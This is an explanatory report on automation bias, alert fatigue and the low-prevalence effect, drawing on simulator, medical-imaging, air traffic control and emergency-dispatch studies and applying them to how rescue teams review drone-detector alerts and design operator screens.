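These numbers are alarming, but they come from comparing wrong suggestions with right ones, not with no suggestion. If an inexperienced reader working alone would have rated 60 per cent of the mammograms correctly (an invented figure), about 40 points of the 60-point drop would be harm from the wrong suggestions, and the other 20 or so would be help from the right ones.

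*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* describes a smaller experiment that avoids this problem because its nine readers assessed the same 20 brain scans with and without AI marks. Sometimes the AI marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm, a weak bulge in an artery. Inexperienced readers called 19 of 30 such cases unremarkable without the AI, but only 7 with it. The number fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers. Thirty ratings per group from nine readers probably means only three people in each group, so the exact sizes of these effects are not reliable. Still, this is probably the closest of these tasks to checking a search alert, because readers look for a small abnormality in a large picture that already has a mark on it.

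Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. The AI improved their accuracy overall, but it also led them to replace a correct estimate with a wrong one at a rate of about 7 per cent, which is within the range from the older medical studies. More experienced participants relied on the AI less. The 7 per cent figure isn't directly comparable with the mammogram figures, because it counts correct answers that people abandoned, while the mammogram figures count all correct answers after wrong advice.

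Experience therefore seems to protect people from wrong suggestions, but not reliably. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of automation bias in nine studies and no evidence of it in four. In all four, experts did a task from their own work. Some of the nine studies also used experts in this way, and the bias was much weaker in those. Several of the others used paid online workers who had little reason to take care and were doing unfamiliar tasks, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. But the radiologists who saw wrong ratings were experts doing familiar work, and even the most experienced got more than half of those cases wrong.

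None of these imaging results shows that experience prevents omissions. Mosier's research group found that experienced pilots were more prone to omission errors, perhaps because they had seen the automation work so many times. An experienced rescuer may quickly reject an alert that marks a rock, but be no more likely than anyone else to open a photograph the system did not flag.

### Aircraft identification in nine countries

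In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. Participants saw ten pictures, some partly hidden, and had 7 or 10 seconds for each. In most rounds, they then received advice that supposedly came from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was randomly right or wrong.

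Participants switched their answers after 23 per cent of the advice. When the advice came from an AI, the chance of switching was about 20 per cent for people who knew least about AI, 25 per cent for those with a little more knowledge and experience, and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the peak to overconfidence among people who know just enough to think they understand the technology. The percentages include switches both towards and away from the right answer, so they are not error rates.

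The task was also hard. In the practice rounds, with no time limit and nothing hidden, participants averaged 2.65 out of 5, barely better than chance. Some participants read that the system had "undergone extensive testing", and someone who is close to guessing has good reason to take advice from a system described that way.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point. It compared them with 702 members of the public from the original sample who were also 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where the picture showed enough to check the AI's advice, the cadets followed wrong advice 8.3 per cent of the time and the public group 18.2 per cent, after adjustment for differences such as age and skill at the task.

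The researchers suggest that military training may help, but accept that they can't prove it. The cadets took part three years later than the public and scored 77 per cent in practice, compared with the public's 52 per cent. The adjustment for practice scores helps, but may not capture everything that makes someone good at recognising aircraft and confident enough to stand by an answer.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of rounds. That would make distrust a far bigger problem than automation bias, but the figure is doubtful. They describe these as rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant, yet the analysis seems to include rounds in which the person already agreed with the AI and had nothing to change. The 702 participants each did five easier rounds and received AI advice in about 45 per cent of them, which makes roughly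 1,580 rounds with advice, and the analysis includes 1,592. If it does include rounds of agreement, the 45 per cent rejection rate greatly overstates how often people refused good advice. The reported rates at which wrong advice misled people could also be too low, because the AI could not mislead someone who had already made the same mistake.

### Working against the clock

In the pathology experiment, half of the images came with a time limit, and the experts gave more weight to the AI's estimates on those images. Time pressure did not make them abandon correct answers more often, but when they did abandon one, they ended up further from the truth than without the limit.

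Studies conflict on how time pressure affects people's dependence on automation. Rosbach and colleagues cite one experiment in which people depended on it more under time pressure and another in which they depended on it less. In a test described by Salatino et al., people inspected X-ray images for either 4.5 or 9 seconds. They performed worse with the shorter time, with or without a decision aid, and agreed with many of the aid's wrong recommendations. This matters for a rescue team because the estimates of reviewing time for thousands of photographs allowed five seconds per alert.

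A hurried reviewer is therefore likely to make more errors, but these may not all come from trusting the detector. The reviewer might also dismiss every alert because that is quicker. The team would have to test its reviewers at the speed it expects of them.

Newer research mostly confirms that wrong output misleads people, but the size of the effect varies greatly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly notes that the strength and persistence of automation bias appear to depend on the task, the interface and who is accountable. Romeo and Conti (2025) observe in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* that research on the bias in modern AI-driven workplaces remains limited.

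### Is it irrational to trust a system that is usually right?

A person who follows a good system will sometimes follow it into an error, and calling every such error a bias would be unfair. Suppose a reviewer is right with probability H and the system with probability S. They have two equally likely answers to choose between, and their mistakes are independent. If they disagree, the chance that the system is right is

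**S × (1 − H) / [S × (1 − H) + H × (1 − S)]**

When a reviewer and the system disagree on a yes-or-no question, the system is more likely to be right if it is more accurate than she is overall. Suppose their errors are independent, and she is right 52 per cent of the time and the system 90 per cent. The system is then right in about 89 per cent of their disagreements, so she should switch to its answer. If she is right 95 per cent of the time, that figure falls to 32 per cent and she should keep her own answer.

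The same reasoning applies to estimates. Researchers calculate the weight of advice by dividing how far someone moves towards the advice by the distance between the advice and their first estimate. A pathologist who moves from 40 to 50 per cent when the AI suggests 60 has a weight of 10/20, or 0.5. Averaging two independent estimates, which also gives a weight of 0.5, is often sensible, but people usually move only about 30 per cent of the way. The experts in the pathology experiment gave the AI nearly as much influence as their own first estimates. Rosbach and colleagues call this anchoring, but the AI also made the experts more accurate overall, so much of that movement may have been good judgement.

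Rejecting a machine's output can also be deadly. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a civilian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had identified the aircraft correctly, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

But the objection doesn't excuse the students in the simulator, who could have checked with a glance at gauges they knew were always right. H can also vary from picture to picture. If a reviewer can plainly see a crack in a stone, her chance of being right about that stone is far above her average, and the system's general record is a poor reason to disregard what she sees.

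People who know that advice may be wrong, but not how often, are harder to judge. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) had people tell enemy fighters from civilians in a simulation and then hear a robot's opinion. UC Merced's *Study* (2024) reports that about two-thirds changed their minds when the robot disagreed. The researchers had warned them that the robot had limited abilities, but not that its advice was random. Following the advice could not have made anyone more accurate, though a person with only a poor view might reasonably have guessed that it would.

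In a search, the objection is weakest for alerts, almost all of which are false, and much stronger for unmarked photographs, almost all of which are empty. In the earlier example of 8,000 photographs with the missing person in four, a reviewer who assumed that every unmarked photograph was empty would be right more than 99 per cent of the time. But she could still miss the only person the team was looking for, and her high accuracy is a poor defence of the assumption when a single error could be fatal.

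### Comparing errors with and without the aid

*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) finds that definitions of overreliance agree that it requires a measurable failure of judgement or oversight. Agreement between people and a machine is not such a failure, because two competent readers will agree most of the time without influencing each other. Campagner et al. (2026) analysed about 15,000 decisions by 330 clinicians and found that decisions matched the AI's in up to 81 per cent of cases, while appropriate reliance and the AI's actual influence varied.

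Counting only the cases where someone matches the machine's wrong answer is a better measure of automation bias, but it still overstates the machine's effect because it includes people who would have made the same mistake alone. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, an experiment with trainee doctors, uses this measure. In the brain-scan experiment, inexperienced readers failed to call 23 of 30 harmless cases unremarkable when the AI had marked them, and the same readers failed on 11 without the AI. The marks therefore account for about 12 of the 23 errors.

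A rescue team can make the same comparison with photographs in which it knows where the people are. Let R be the detector's recall and u the share of people that reviewers find without it. With the detector's marks on the screen, they find a share a of the people it flagged and a share b of those it missed. The detector helps them find more people overall when

**R × (a − u) > (1 − R) × (u − b)**

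The left side is the gain in finding people the detector marked, and the right side is the loss in finding people it did not mark. Any such loss is evidence that the detector caused omission errors.

Suppose u is 0.66, the share that people found unaided in the trial by Gotovac and colleagues, and a and b have invented values of 0.90 and 0.30. At a recall of 80 per cent, reviewers with the detector find 78 per cent of the people, so relying on it is justified even though it makes them worse at finding those it missed. The break-even recall is 60 per cent. At 40 per cent, about the highest recall of any detector in *AegisBench* in the thickest smoke, reviewers find only 54 per cent, fewer than they would find without the detector.

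If reviewers open only the marked photographs, b is zero and the break-even recall rises to 73 per cent. Nobody's psychology is to blame for the misses in that case, because whoever designed the procedure decided that those pictures would stay closed. It may still be the right decision. If there is time to read only half of the photographs without the detector, reviewers will find about 33 per cent of the people, and a recall of 37 per cent is enough to beat that. (People whom the detector misses are often harder for humans to see as well, so a careful team would measure u separately for them.)

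In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* argues that people working with AI should also be compared with the AI working alone. People who can't tell when a system is wrong will sometimes overrule it when it is right. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) reserves the word "synergy" for results that beat both the person alone and the AI alone. The participants in the trial by Gotovac and colleagues did not meet that standard for finding people. They found 72 per cent of the targets when the detector had marked 90 per cent, so of every 100 targets they must have passed over at least 18 that the detector had marked. Still, no coordinator could have sent a team to every mark.

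### How far the findings apply to a search

None of the experiments on automation bias described here took place during a real search, and none measured how often trained rescuers miss a living person because a detector raised no alert. Medical research has a similar gap. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review for people who perform ultrasound scans, says that its evidence comes from other kinds of imaging because no comparable experiment had given them wrong AI suggestions during a scan.

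| Experiment | Participants | How rare were the targets? | Real stakes? | What it measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skitka, simulated flight | Students | An event about every 40 seconds | No | Omissions and commissions |
| Mosier and colleagues, simulated flight | Professional pilots | Staged failures in each set of flights | No | Omissions and commissions |
| Dratsch and colleagues, mammograms | Radiologists | Every image needed a rating | No | Commissions |
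| Rosbach and colleagues, tumour cells | Pathology experts | Every image needed an estimate | No | Commissions |
| Horowitz and Kahn, aircraft | General public | An aircraft in every picture | No | Changed answers |
| Kahn and colleagues, aircraft | Military cadets | An aircraft in every picture | No | Commissions |

The professionals in these studies knew their fields, but none was searching thousands of nearly empty images. Even experiments with screening images can make targets unrealistically common. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, gave breast radiologists equal numbers of cancer and healthy cases.

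Real stakes could make people more or less likely to accept a wrong alert. A volunteer who knows that a child is missing will probably take more care than a student earning course credit in a study. But she may also be so afraid of dismissing the one correct alert that she accepts a wrong one and sends a team to a stone.

The rarity of targets probably affects the two errors differently. In the mammogram experiment, Dratsch and colleagues first showed radiologists ten correct suggestions in a row. Nobody checking search alerts will have that experience, and a reviewer who has seen a few hundred alerts for rocks and bushes has good reason to doubt the next one. Reviewers in a search are therefore probably less prone to commission errors (accepting wrong alerts) than those radiologists were, and the greater danger with alerts may be that they dismiss a real one.

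Nothing comparable teaches the reviewer to doubt an unmarked photograph, so with each uneventful hour she can grow more confident that unmarked photographs contain no targets, even if the detector has poor recall. According to a review by Lyell and Coiera that Kahn and colleagues quote, people made significantly more errors of automation bias with aids that were always highly accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied. A detector with poor recall looks like one of those highly accurate aids to a reviewer who never learns what it missed.

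## Why people stop responding to alerts

Alert fatigue is the opposite of automation bias. People respond more slowly to alerts, or stop responding, after seeing many that needed no action. Reducing one problem can make the other worse. A coordinator who tells reviewers to be more sceptical of the detector may prevent some wasted trips, but may also lead a reviewer to dismiss a real casualty.

### Compliance and reliance

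People can depend on an alerting system in two ways. In *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler define compliance as the tendency to act when an alert appears, and reliance as the tendency not to act when there is none. A reviewer who enlarges every marked spot has high compliance, and if she also leaves the unmarked photographs closed, she has high reliance too.

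People have reason to comply less with an alert system that gives false alarms and to rely less on one that misses events. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested whether people keep the two responses separate. Thirty-two students followed a moving target with a joystick while watching a gauge for failures. The gauge was deliberately hard to read, so checking it took some mental arithmetic. Each student did 80 scored trials, half of which contained a failure.

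One group had no aid and another had a perfect one. A third group's aid signalled all 40 failures but also raised 32 false alarms. The last group's aid raised no false alarms but missed 32 of the 40 failures. Each faulty aid was right in 60 per cent of trials. The students knew which kind of error to expect, and the screen flashed green or red after each trial to show whether they had answered correctly.

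| Aid | Detection score (d′, higher is better) | Response time after a correct alert |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.03 | 0.91 seconds (same trials, no alert) |
| Perfect | 3.20 | 0.41 seconds |
| Many false alarms | 2.04 | 1.69 seconds |
| Many misses | 2.61 | 0.37 seconds |

Students whose aid often missed failures still responded to its alerts at once, so misses did not reduce their compliance. Students whose aid raised many false alarms took nearly twice as long to respond as students with no aid, probably because they checked the gauge first. Even so, they accepted about a third of the false alarms.

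False alarms also reduced reliance. This aid never missed a failure, so the students could safely have ignored the gauge until the aid gave an alert. But their joystick error in the quiet periods averaged 243, compared with 131 or less for the groups with a perfect aid or none, which suggests they kept checking the gauge. Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms are so noticeable and annoying that people lose trust in the whole system. In a search, this distrust could help if it led a reviewer to open more unmarked photographs, but she would have less time for other work.

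Dixon's conclusion that false alarms do more damage than misses doesn't carry over well to a search. Dixon's students caught 95 per cent of the failures their aid missed, whereas the students in Skitka's simulator overlooked about 41 per cent of the events theirs failed to announce. Dixon's students expected misses, saw many of them and got feedback within seconds. A reviewer on a mountain search gets no such feedback when she skips a photograph that shows the missing person.

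### How reliable an aid has to be

In 2007 Wickens and Dixon pooled 20 studies of imperfect aids and found that people generally did worse with an aid than without one when the aid was less than about 70 per cent reliable. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* gives a threshold nearer 75 per cent and warns that people may keep depending on an aid that is less reliable than that.

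Such a reliability figure is a poor guide for a search, though it would be convenient to write into a purchase contract. Reliability here means the share of all cases that the aid classifies correctly, including those where it rightly raises no alert, so almost any system scores well when targets are rare. Software that checked Copenhagen's emergency calls for cardiac arrests classified about 97 per cent of calls correctly, but it would have scored 99 per cent by never raising an alert. More than four in five of the alerts it did raise were false.

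The reliability figure also doesn't show whether an aid's errors are misses or false alarms. Both faulty aids in the gauge experiment were 60 per cent reliable, but students detected failures significantly better when the aid missed many of them than when it raised many false alarms.

High reliability doesn't guarantee that people will use an aid well either. In *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, participants had an aid that would be right about 93 per cent of the time at a neutral threshold, but they combined its advice with their own judgement much less efficiently than pairs of people combined theirs. A team would learn more by comparing how many people its reviewers find with and without the detector than by requiring the detector to be 70 per cent reliable.

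### Air traffic controllers and false alerts

Air traffic controllers have received false alerts for decades. Their software raises a conflict alert when two aircraft seem likely to pass too close. In *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) examined radar tracks around 495 of these alerts and found that 45 per cent were false. The share ranged from 28 to 58 per cent across control centres.

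The centres with the most false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but the researchers found no evidence that the unanswered alerts were true or that responses came later. This suggests that false alerts had not taught controllers to ignore the system. A conference version, *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, also reports that aircraft in those centres were no more likely to come too close to each other. Controllers had often changed an aircraft's course before the alert appeared, because they had already seen the problem on radar.

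An unanswered alert is weak evidence of fatigue. *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control* found that controllers did not respond to most of the alerts it examined, but many of those alerts were very brief. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008) estimated in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments* that 62 per cent of conflict alerts and 91 per cent of low-altitude warnings in en-route centres were nuisances. Answering all of those would have left controllers less time for the aircraft.

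The controllers were better protected against ignoring alerts than a search reviewer is. They were already watching the aircraft, but a reviewer may not see a photograph until the detector marks it. About half of the controllers' alerts were true, compared with about one in 2,400 in the earlier example of 8,000 photographs.

### Missing targets because they are rare

A reviewer can also miss a real target because she rarely sees one, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people look for tools among other objects on a cluttered background, a task a bit like screening luggage. Participants missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30 per cent when only one picture in a hundred did.

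When targets are rare, people usually raise fewer false alarms as well, according to *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* (Cox, 2026). This suggests that they demand stronger evidence before reporting a target and give up sooner on pictures that seem empty. For moving displays, which are more like drone video, *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* argues that what matters is the demand for stronger evidence, not giving up sooner. If so, telling reviewers to look longer may not help much.

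*Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners* (Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues, 2013) found that trained screeners miss rare targets, as participants in laboratory studies do. An early objection to the laboratory findings was that participants had noticed the targets but pressed the wrong key in haste, and could correct themselves if allowed to. This may explain some of their errors.

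The best evidence on experts comes from a Boston hospital. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, mixed 100 old mammograms into the normal work of 14 breast radiologists over nine months. Half of these showed cancer, but the researchers added them slowly enough that only about 1 per cent of all the cases showed cancer. The radiologists missed 30 per cent of the inserted cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 mammograms in a single session, with cancer in half the cases, and missed 12 per cent. All six found the same 7 of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic.

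Rarity wasn't the only difference. The radiologists knew that the later session was a study and that no patient's treatment depended on it, so they may have been more willing to give positive answers. Their false alarms rose from 20 to 27 per cent, though that could be chance. But they had more reason to be careful in the clinic, where they believed the patients were real, and they still missed more there.

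Not every experiment finds this effect. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* reports no increase in misses when targets were rare, possibly because its task was fairly easy. In *Hip fracture or not*, specialists became more reluctant to report a fracture when fractures were rare, but non-specialists became more willing. A volunteer with little training might therefore report more false sightings when there are few people to find.

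Targets in a search are far rarer than one in a hundred. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players found 92 per cent of the illegal items that appeared more than 1 per cent of the time, but only 27 per cent of those that appeared less than 0.15 per cent of the time. The players were looking for 78 kinds of item, so a reviewer looking only for a person should do better, though nobody knows by how much.

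According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe's group tested seven ways to stop people missing rare targets in the laboratory, including slowing their responses and having two people search together. Only short bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and they also increased false alarms.

### The emergency-call trial in Copenhagen

*Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) reports a randomised trial of alerts like these in real emergencies. It took place at Copenhagen's emergency service, where nurses and paramedics handle about 130,000 calls a year. When these dispatchers recognise a cardiac arrest, they send help and tell the caller how to give CPR (chest compressions that keep blood moving). In the trial, software monitored the calls and recalculated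 the probability of a cardiac arrest every second. If the probability passed a threshold, a conspicuous alert could appear on the dispatcher's main screen. Dispatchers could ignore the alert, but if they accepted it, they were to send an ambulance and a vehicle with a doctor immediately.

The trial ran from September 2018 to December 2019. When the software flagged a possible cardiac arrest, the system randomly either showed the dispatcher the alert or hid it. The researchers randomised 5,242 calls, then excluded 4,588, mostly because no cardiac arrest had occurred, which left 654 confirmed cases.

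| | Alert shown | Alert hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed arrests | 318 | 336 |
| Dispatcher recognised the arrest | 296 (93.1%) | 304 (90.5%) |
| Average time to recognition | About 1.7 minutes | About 1.7 minutes |
| Dispatcher began CPR instructions | 206 (64.8%) | 208 (61.9%) |

None of these differences was statistically significant. On average, dispatchers who saw the alert recognised the cardiac arrest 20 seconds after the alert appeared, and those who did not see it took 22 seconds from the same point in the call, so the alert seems to have changed very little.

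The software itself recognised more arrests than the dispatchers. It processed 169,049 calls, of which 1,110 concerned arrests that count in this comparison.

| | Software | Dispatchers |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 85.0% | 77.5% |
| Share of other calls correctly left unflagged | 97.4% | 99.6% |
| Precision | 17.8% | 55.8% |

The result was disappointing partly because the alerts had little room to help. The trial included only cardiac arrests that the software had flagged, and dispatchers recognised 90.5 per cent of those without seeing the alert. The alerts could therefore have added at most 9.5 percentage points, but the researchers had planned the trial's size around a difference of 10. The observed gain of 2.6 points has a 95 per cent interval of roughly −2 to +7, so a modest benefit remains possible.

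Blomberg and colleagues put more weight on dispatchers not complying with the alerts. More than four in five alerts were false, so a dispatcher had good reason to keep questioning the caller before sending a doctor. The software also gave no reasons for its alerts (*What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence*), so she couldn't check whether it had detected something she had missed. Blomberg's team say they should have trained the dispatchers more. They also suspect that dispatchers applied what they learned from the alerts they saw to calls where the alert was hidden, which would have narrowed the gap between the groups.

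The trial can't distinguish between these explanations. It also doesn't show whether compliance fell over the 16 months. A decline would have been clearer evidence of alert fatigue than low compliance alone.

The trial also did not test whether dispatchers would come to rely on the software. It missed about 15 per cent of the cardiac arrests, or some 166 calls, and none of those could enter the trial. Dispatchers had little reason to find the absence of an alert reassuring, since the system hid half the alerts and was down for a quarter of all calls. If a service showed every alert and fixed the servers, its dispatchers might begin to treat the absence of an alert as a sign that the patient's heart was beating.

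If dispatchers had followed every alert, they would have recognised 54 more cardiac arrests. In the group that saw the alerts, they would also have recognised the other arrests about 20 seconds sooner. If treatment had also started that much sooner, survival in those cases would have been nearly two percentage points higher, based on the earlier figure of 5.5 points a minute. Dispatchers would have made 1,519 extra ambulance dispatches, an increase of 2.7 per cent. The increase would have been larger, but they had already sent the full cardiac arrest response to nearly two-thirds of the false alerts.

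Following the alerts would mean about 28 extra dispatches for each extra cardiac arrest recognised. This is worthwhile if missing an arrest is more than 28 times as bad as sending an ambulance unnecessarily. Most people would probably say it is, except when the ambulance is the last one free.

### Newer work on emergency calls

Later research has not settled whether better alerts would change what dispatchers do. *Artificial intelligence in cardiopulmonary resuscitation*, a systematic review, includes only three studies on recognising arrests and activating the emergency response. A newer model might raise fewer false alarms than the Copenhagen model, which dates from 2018 or earlier, but a service would still have to test it with dispatchers.

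Some newer work uses AI for a different task. UC San Diego's *AI Powered CPR Coach Outperforms 911 Dispatchers in Guiding Bystander Resuscitation* compares AI-generated CPR instructions with those dispatchers gave in 12 real calls. Twelve calls are enough for a proof of concept, but the comparison doesn't show how a dispatcher would respond to an alert during a live call.

In the region around Copenhagen, dispatchers can alert trained volunteers near a patient in cardiac arrest. *Study reveals major differences in emergency dispatch of community first responders* (Hildebrandt, 2026) reports that they did so in only 57 per cent of eligible cases, and that the findings have led to changes in the system. Even a detector that recognised every arrest would leave that gap if its alert stopped at the dispatcher, who would still have to alert the volunteers.

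### Choosing a threshold that reviewers can live with

A team whose reviewers are ignoring alerts will be tempted to raise the alert threshold. That spares their attention but lowers recall. Let R be the detector's recall and c the share of real alerts that reviewers accept. Together they find R × c of the people in the photographs. Lowering the threshold from setting 1 to setting 2 finds more people only if

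**R2 × c2 > R1 × c1**

In the two-stage detector that Venkat and Anjali tested, the lower threshold raised recall from 53.7 to 61.6 per cent. Reviewers will find more targets at the lower threshold as long as the share of real alerts they accept (c) falls by less than 13 per cent of its value (0.537 / 0.616 = 0.87). If they accept 70 per cent of real alerts at the higher threshold, as in Wolfe's experiment with rare tools, they have to accept at least 61 per cent at the lower one to find as many targets.

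Nobody has measured how c changes in a real search. Real alerts are extremely rare at both settings, so the extra rarity may make little difference, but reviewing nearly twice as many alerts also takes nearly twice as many hours at a screen. A team can measure c at both settings with its own reviewers and test photographs, provided the sessions are as long as a real search and real targets are as rare.

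If the lower threshold passes this test, the team still has to decide whether finding the extra people justifies the extra work. In that example, each additional true alert came with about 12,900 additional false ones, which would take 18 hours to review at five seconds each. That is little time to spend to find someone alive, unless it keeps the team from looking at photographs of a valley where the person is more likely to be.

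A team can also keep a low threshold and ask less of people when an alert appears. Copenhagen's protocol called for the most demanding response straight away. The trial didn't test this, but an alert could instead prompt the dispatcher to ask again whether the patient is breathing normally, which takes seconds and might make her more willing to act on the answer.

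## What the operator's screen should show

The Copenhagen dispatchers saw a conspicuous alert on their screens with no explanation, so they could only believe it or keep questioning the caller. Someone reviewing drone photographs can do better if the screen gives her something to check.

### The order in which she needs it

The photograph should come first and fill most of the screen, because it is the only item the operator can judge without relying on the detector. She needs to see both the marked patch enlarged and the ground around it. The surroundings show how big the object is and may include something the detector missed, such as a rucksack ten metres away. One key should hide the detector's box, because its outline can cover the edge of a small object, and another should open the frames taken just before and after. The missing person's description should be beside the picture so that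 the operator doesn't have to remember details such as the colour of a jacket.

The screen should next show where and when the drone took the image. A map with the rescuers' positions lets the operator quickly see that many of the red jackets are theirs. The time matters because someone who was walking or drifting when the drone passed won't be there now.

The screen should give the reason for the alert in one line that the operator can compare with the picture, such as "blue patch, about 40 cm across" or "warmer than the ground". It should then show how often alerts with this score have been right on this kind of ground.

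The screen should also show what the detector can't find in current conditions, for example because the light has fallen below the level the team tested. This warning has to stay up throughout the flight. If it appeared only with alerts, the operator wouldn't see it alongside photographs in which the detector had missed someone.

The screen should show the reason for a deadline and what happens when it passes. A countdown alone only makes the operator rush, but a message such as "Drone turns back at 16:52, picture stays in the queue" lets her decide whether to hurry.

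The screen should list the available actions last, starting with the one that commits the team to least. Asking a colleague to look takes almost no time, and a second drone pass takes a few minutes. Dismissing an alert may mean that nobody ever looks at that spot again, even though it feels like the smallest step. Operators still need to dismiss alerts with a single keypress because they have thousands of false alarms to clear, so the software should keep dismissed alerts on a list where someone can recover them.

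This order follows from what a reviewer has to decide and from the mistakes people made with other displays. None of the experiments below tested it as a whole.

### What "80 per cent confident" has to mean

A score is calibrated if it matches how often the detector is right, so about 80 per cent of alerts scored 0.8 should be real. Detector scores aren't automatically calibrated. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) found that their text-reading AI was accurate but its scores were poorly calibrated, which they call a common problem with neural networks. They corrected the scores by comparing them with the right answers on a separate set of examples.

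A rescue team can make a crude version of this correction by sorting the alerts from its own test into bands of similar scores and counting the real targets in each band. The method needs many alerts, because even if 160 out of 200 are real, the true share could be between about 74 and 85 per cent.

Even a carefully calibrated score is reliable only in conditions like those in which it was tested. Suppose a team photographs 1,000 volunteers, one per photograph, in daylight and again at dusk. The numbers in the table are invented. Its last row applies the results to the earlier example of a search with 8,000 photographs, four of which show the missing person.

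| Alerts with a score of about 0.8 | Daylight | Dusk |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteers flagged | 160 | 40 |
| False alarms | 40 | 80 |
| Share that are real in the test | 80% | 33% |
| Share that are real in the search | 0.2% (1 in 500) | 0.025% (1 in 4,000) |

At dusk the software still shows scores of 0.8, but only a third of the alerts with that score are people, even in the test. A reviewer who learned to trust the score in daylight will trust it far too much at dusk.

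The drop in the last row comes from the base rate. In daylight, 16 per cent of the volunteers fell in this band, so four photographs of the missing person produce an average of 4 × 0.16 = 0.64 real alerts. There are 0.04 false alarms per photograph, or 320 in 8,000 photographs.

These figures can change what the team should do, because one in 500 is above the 0.1 per cent that justified a short drone flight under the cost rule and one in 4,000 is below it. Both figures describe an alert before anyone has looked at the picture, and a reviewer who can make out a sleeve should raise her estimate greatly. If the team has never tested at dusk, the screen should state that no percentage exists for this light.

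The screen should show the figure from a realistic test beside the team's own tally from the search so far. The tally alone would be simpler to display, but it almost always consists entirely of false alarms. Suppose all 340 alerts in this band have turned out to be rocks and litter. Even if one in 500 such alerts is really a person, the team had about an even chance of finding no one in the first 340. "0 out of 340" is accurate, but on its own it would encourage the operator to dismiss the next alert on weak evidence.

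### Scores, frequencies and graded alarms

A frequency such as "1 in 500" is harder to misread than "0.8", but a tired reviewer may not want to think about fractions. Graded alarms, also called likelihood alarms, replace the number with a few levels, such as "strong", "possible" and "weak".

Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz (1988, *Human Factors*) tested graded alarms on people who had to perform a tracking task while watching four numbers and deciding whether they came from a signal. Software also monitored the numbers and showed how likely a signal was. They concluded that automatic monitoring can improve performance on both tasks, and that graded alarms can help people divide their attention without necessarily adding to their load. This is encouraging for a pilot who also has to watch alerts, though judging four numbers is very different from judging a view of a hillside.

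The danger in grading alerts is that reviewers may skip the weak ones. The detector in the earlier example raised 5,122 alerts, about two of them real. Suppose software grades 500 of these as strong, and they contain two-thirds of the real ones on average. Reviewers could read the strong alerts first in about 42 minutes, at five seconds each. But if they came to treat weak alerts as not worth opening, they would miss the other third, just as if someone had raised the alert threshold without telling the coordinator. Reviewers should use the grades to decide which alerts to read first, and the coordinator should decide separately whether to stop before the weak ones.

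| Display | Example | Good for | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.80 | Sorting alerts from one flight | It looks like a probability, and its meaning changes with the light |
| Frequency | About 1 in 500 alerts like this is a person | Deciding whether a second look is worth the cost | It needs a realistic test, and a small number may put people off looking |
| Graded alarm | Strong, possible or weak | Reading quickly while busy | People may skip the weakest grade |

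The screen could sort the queue by grade and show the frequency when the reviewer opens an alert. The raw score can stay in the log for whoever recalibrates the detector.

### Alerts under a high workload

Two master's students at Aalborg University tested alert displays in May 2023 with eight people, mostly from Denmark's emergency management agency. The participants worked online with five simulated drones. Alerts arrived at 6 or 14 a minute for two and a half minutes, with or without explanations. An explanation gave the type of object (human, clothing or trash), the AI's confidence and the object's colours. For each alert, participants chose "ignore" or "mark for inspection", which meant sending colleagues to the spot.

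Participants took 4.3 seconds per alert at the slower rate and 3.2 at the faster one. Explanations made no significant difference to speed or workload. Participants ignored 77 per cent of all alerts, including 48 per cent of those that the students had labelled as worth inspecting. They ignored alerts worth inspecting somewhat more often with explanations than without, though in a group of eight the difference could be chance (p = 0.052). All eight still preferred the version with explanations.

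Their comments suggest that some participants read the percentage as the chance that the object mattered to the search, when it expressed the AI's confidence about the type of object. An operator has good reason to move on from an object labelled trash with 95 per cent confidence, but an object labelled clothing with 55 per cent confidence may be the missing woman's scarf. The screen should therefore show the object type beside the percentage.

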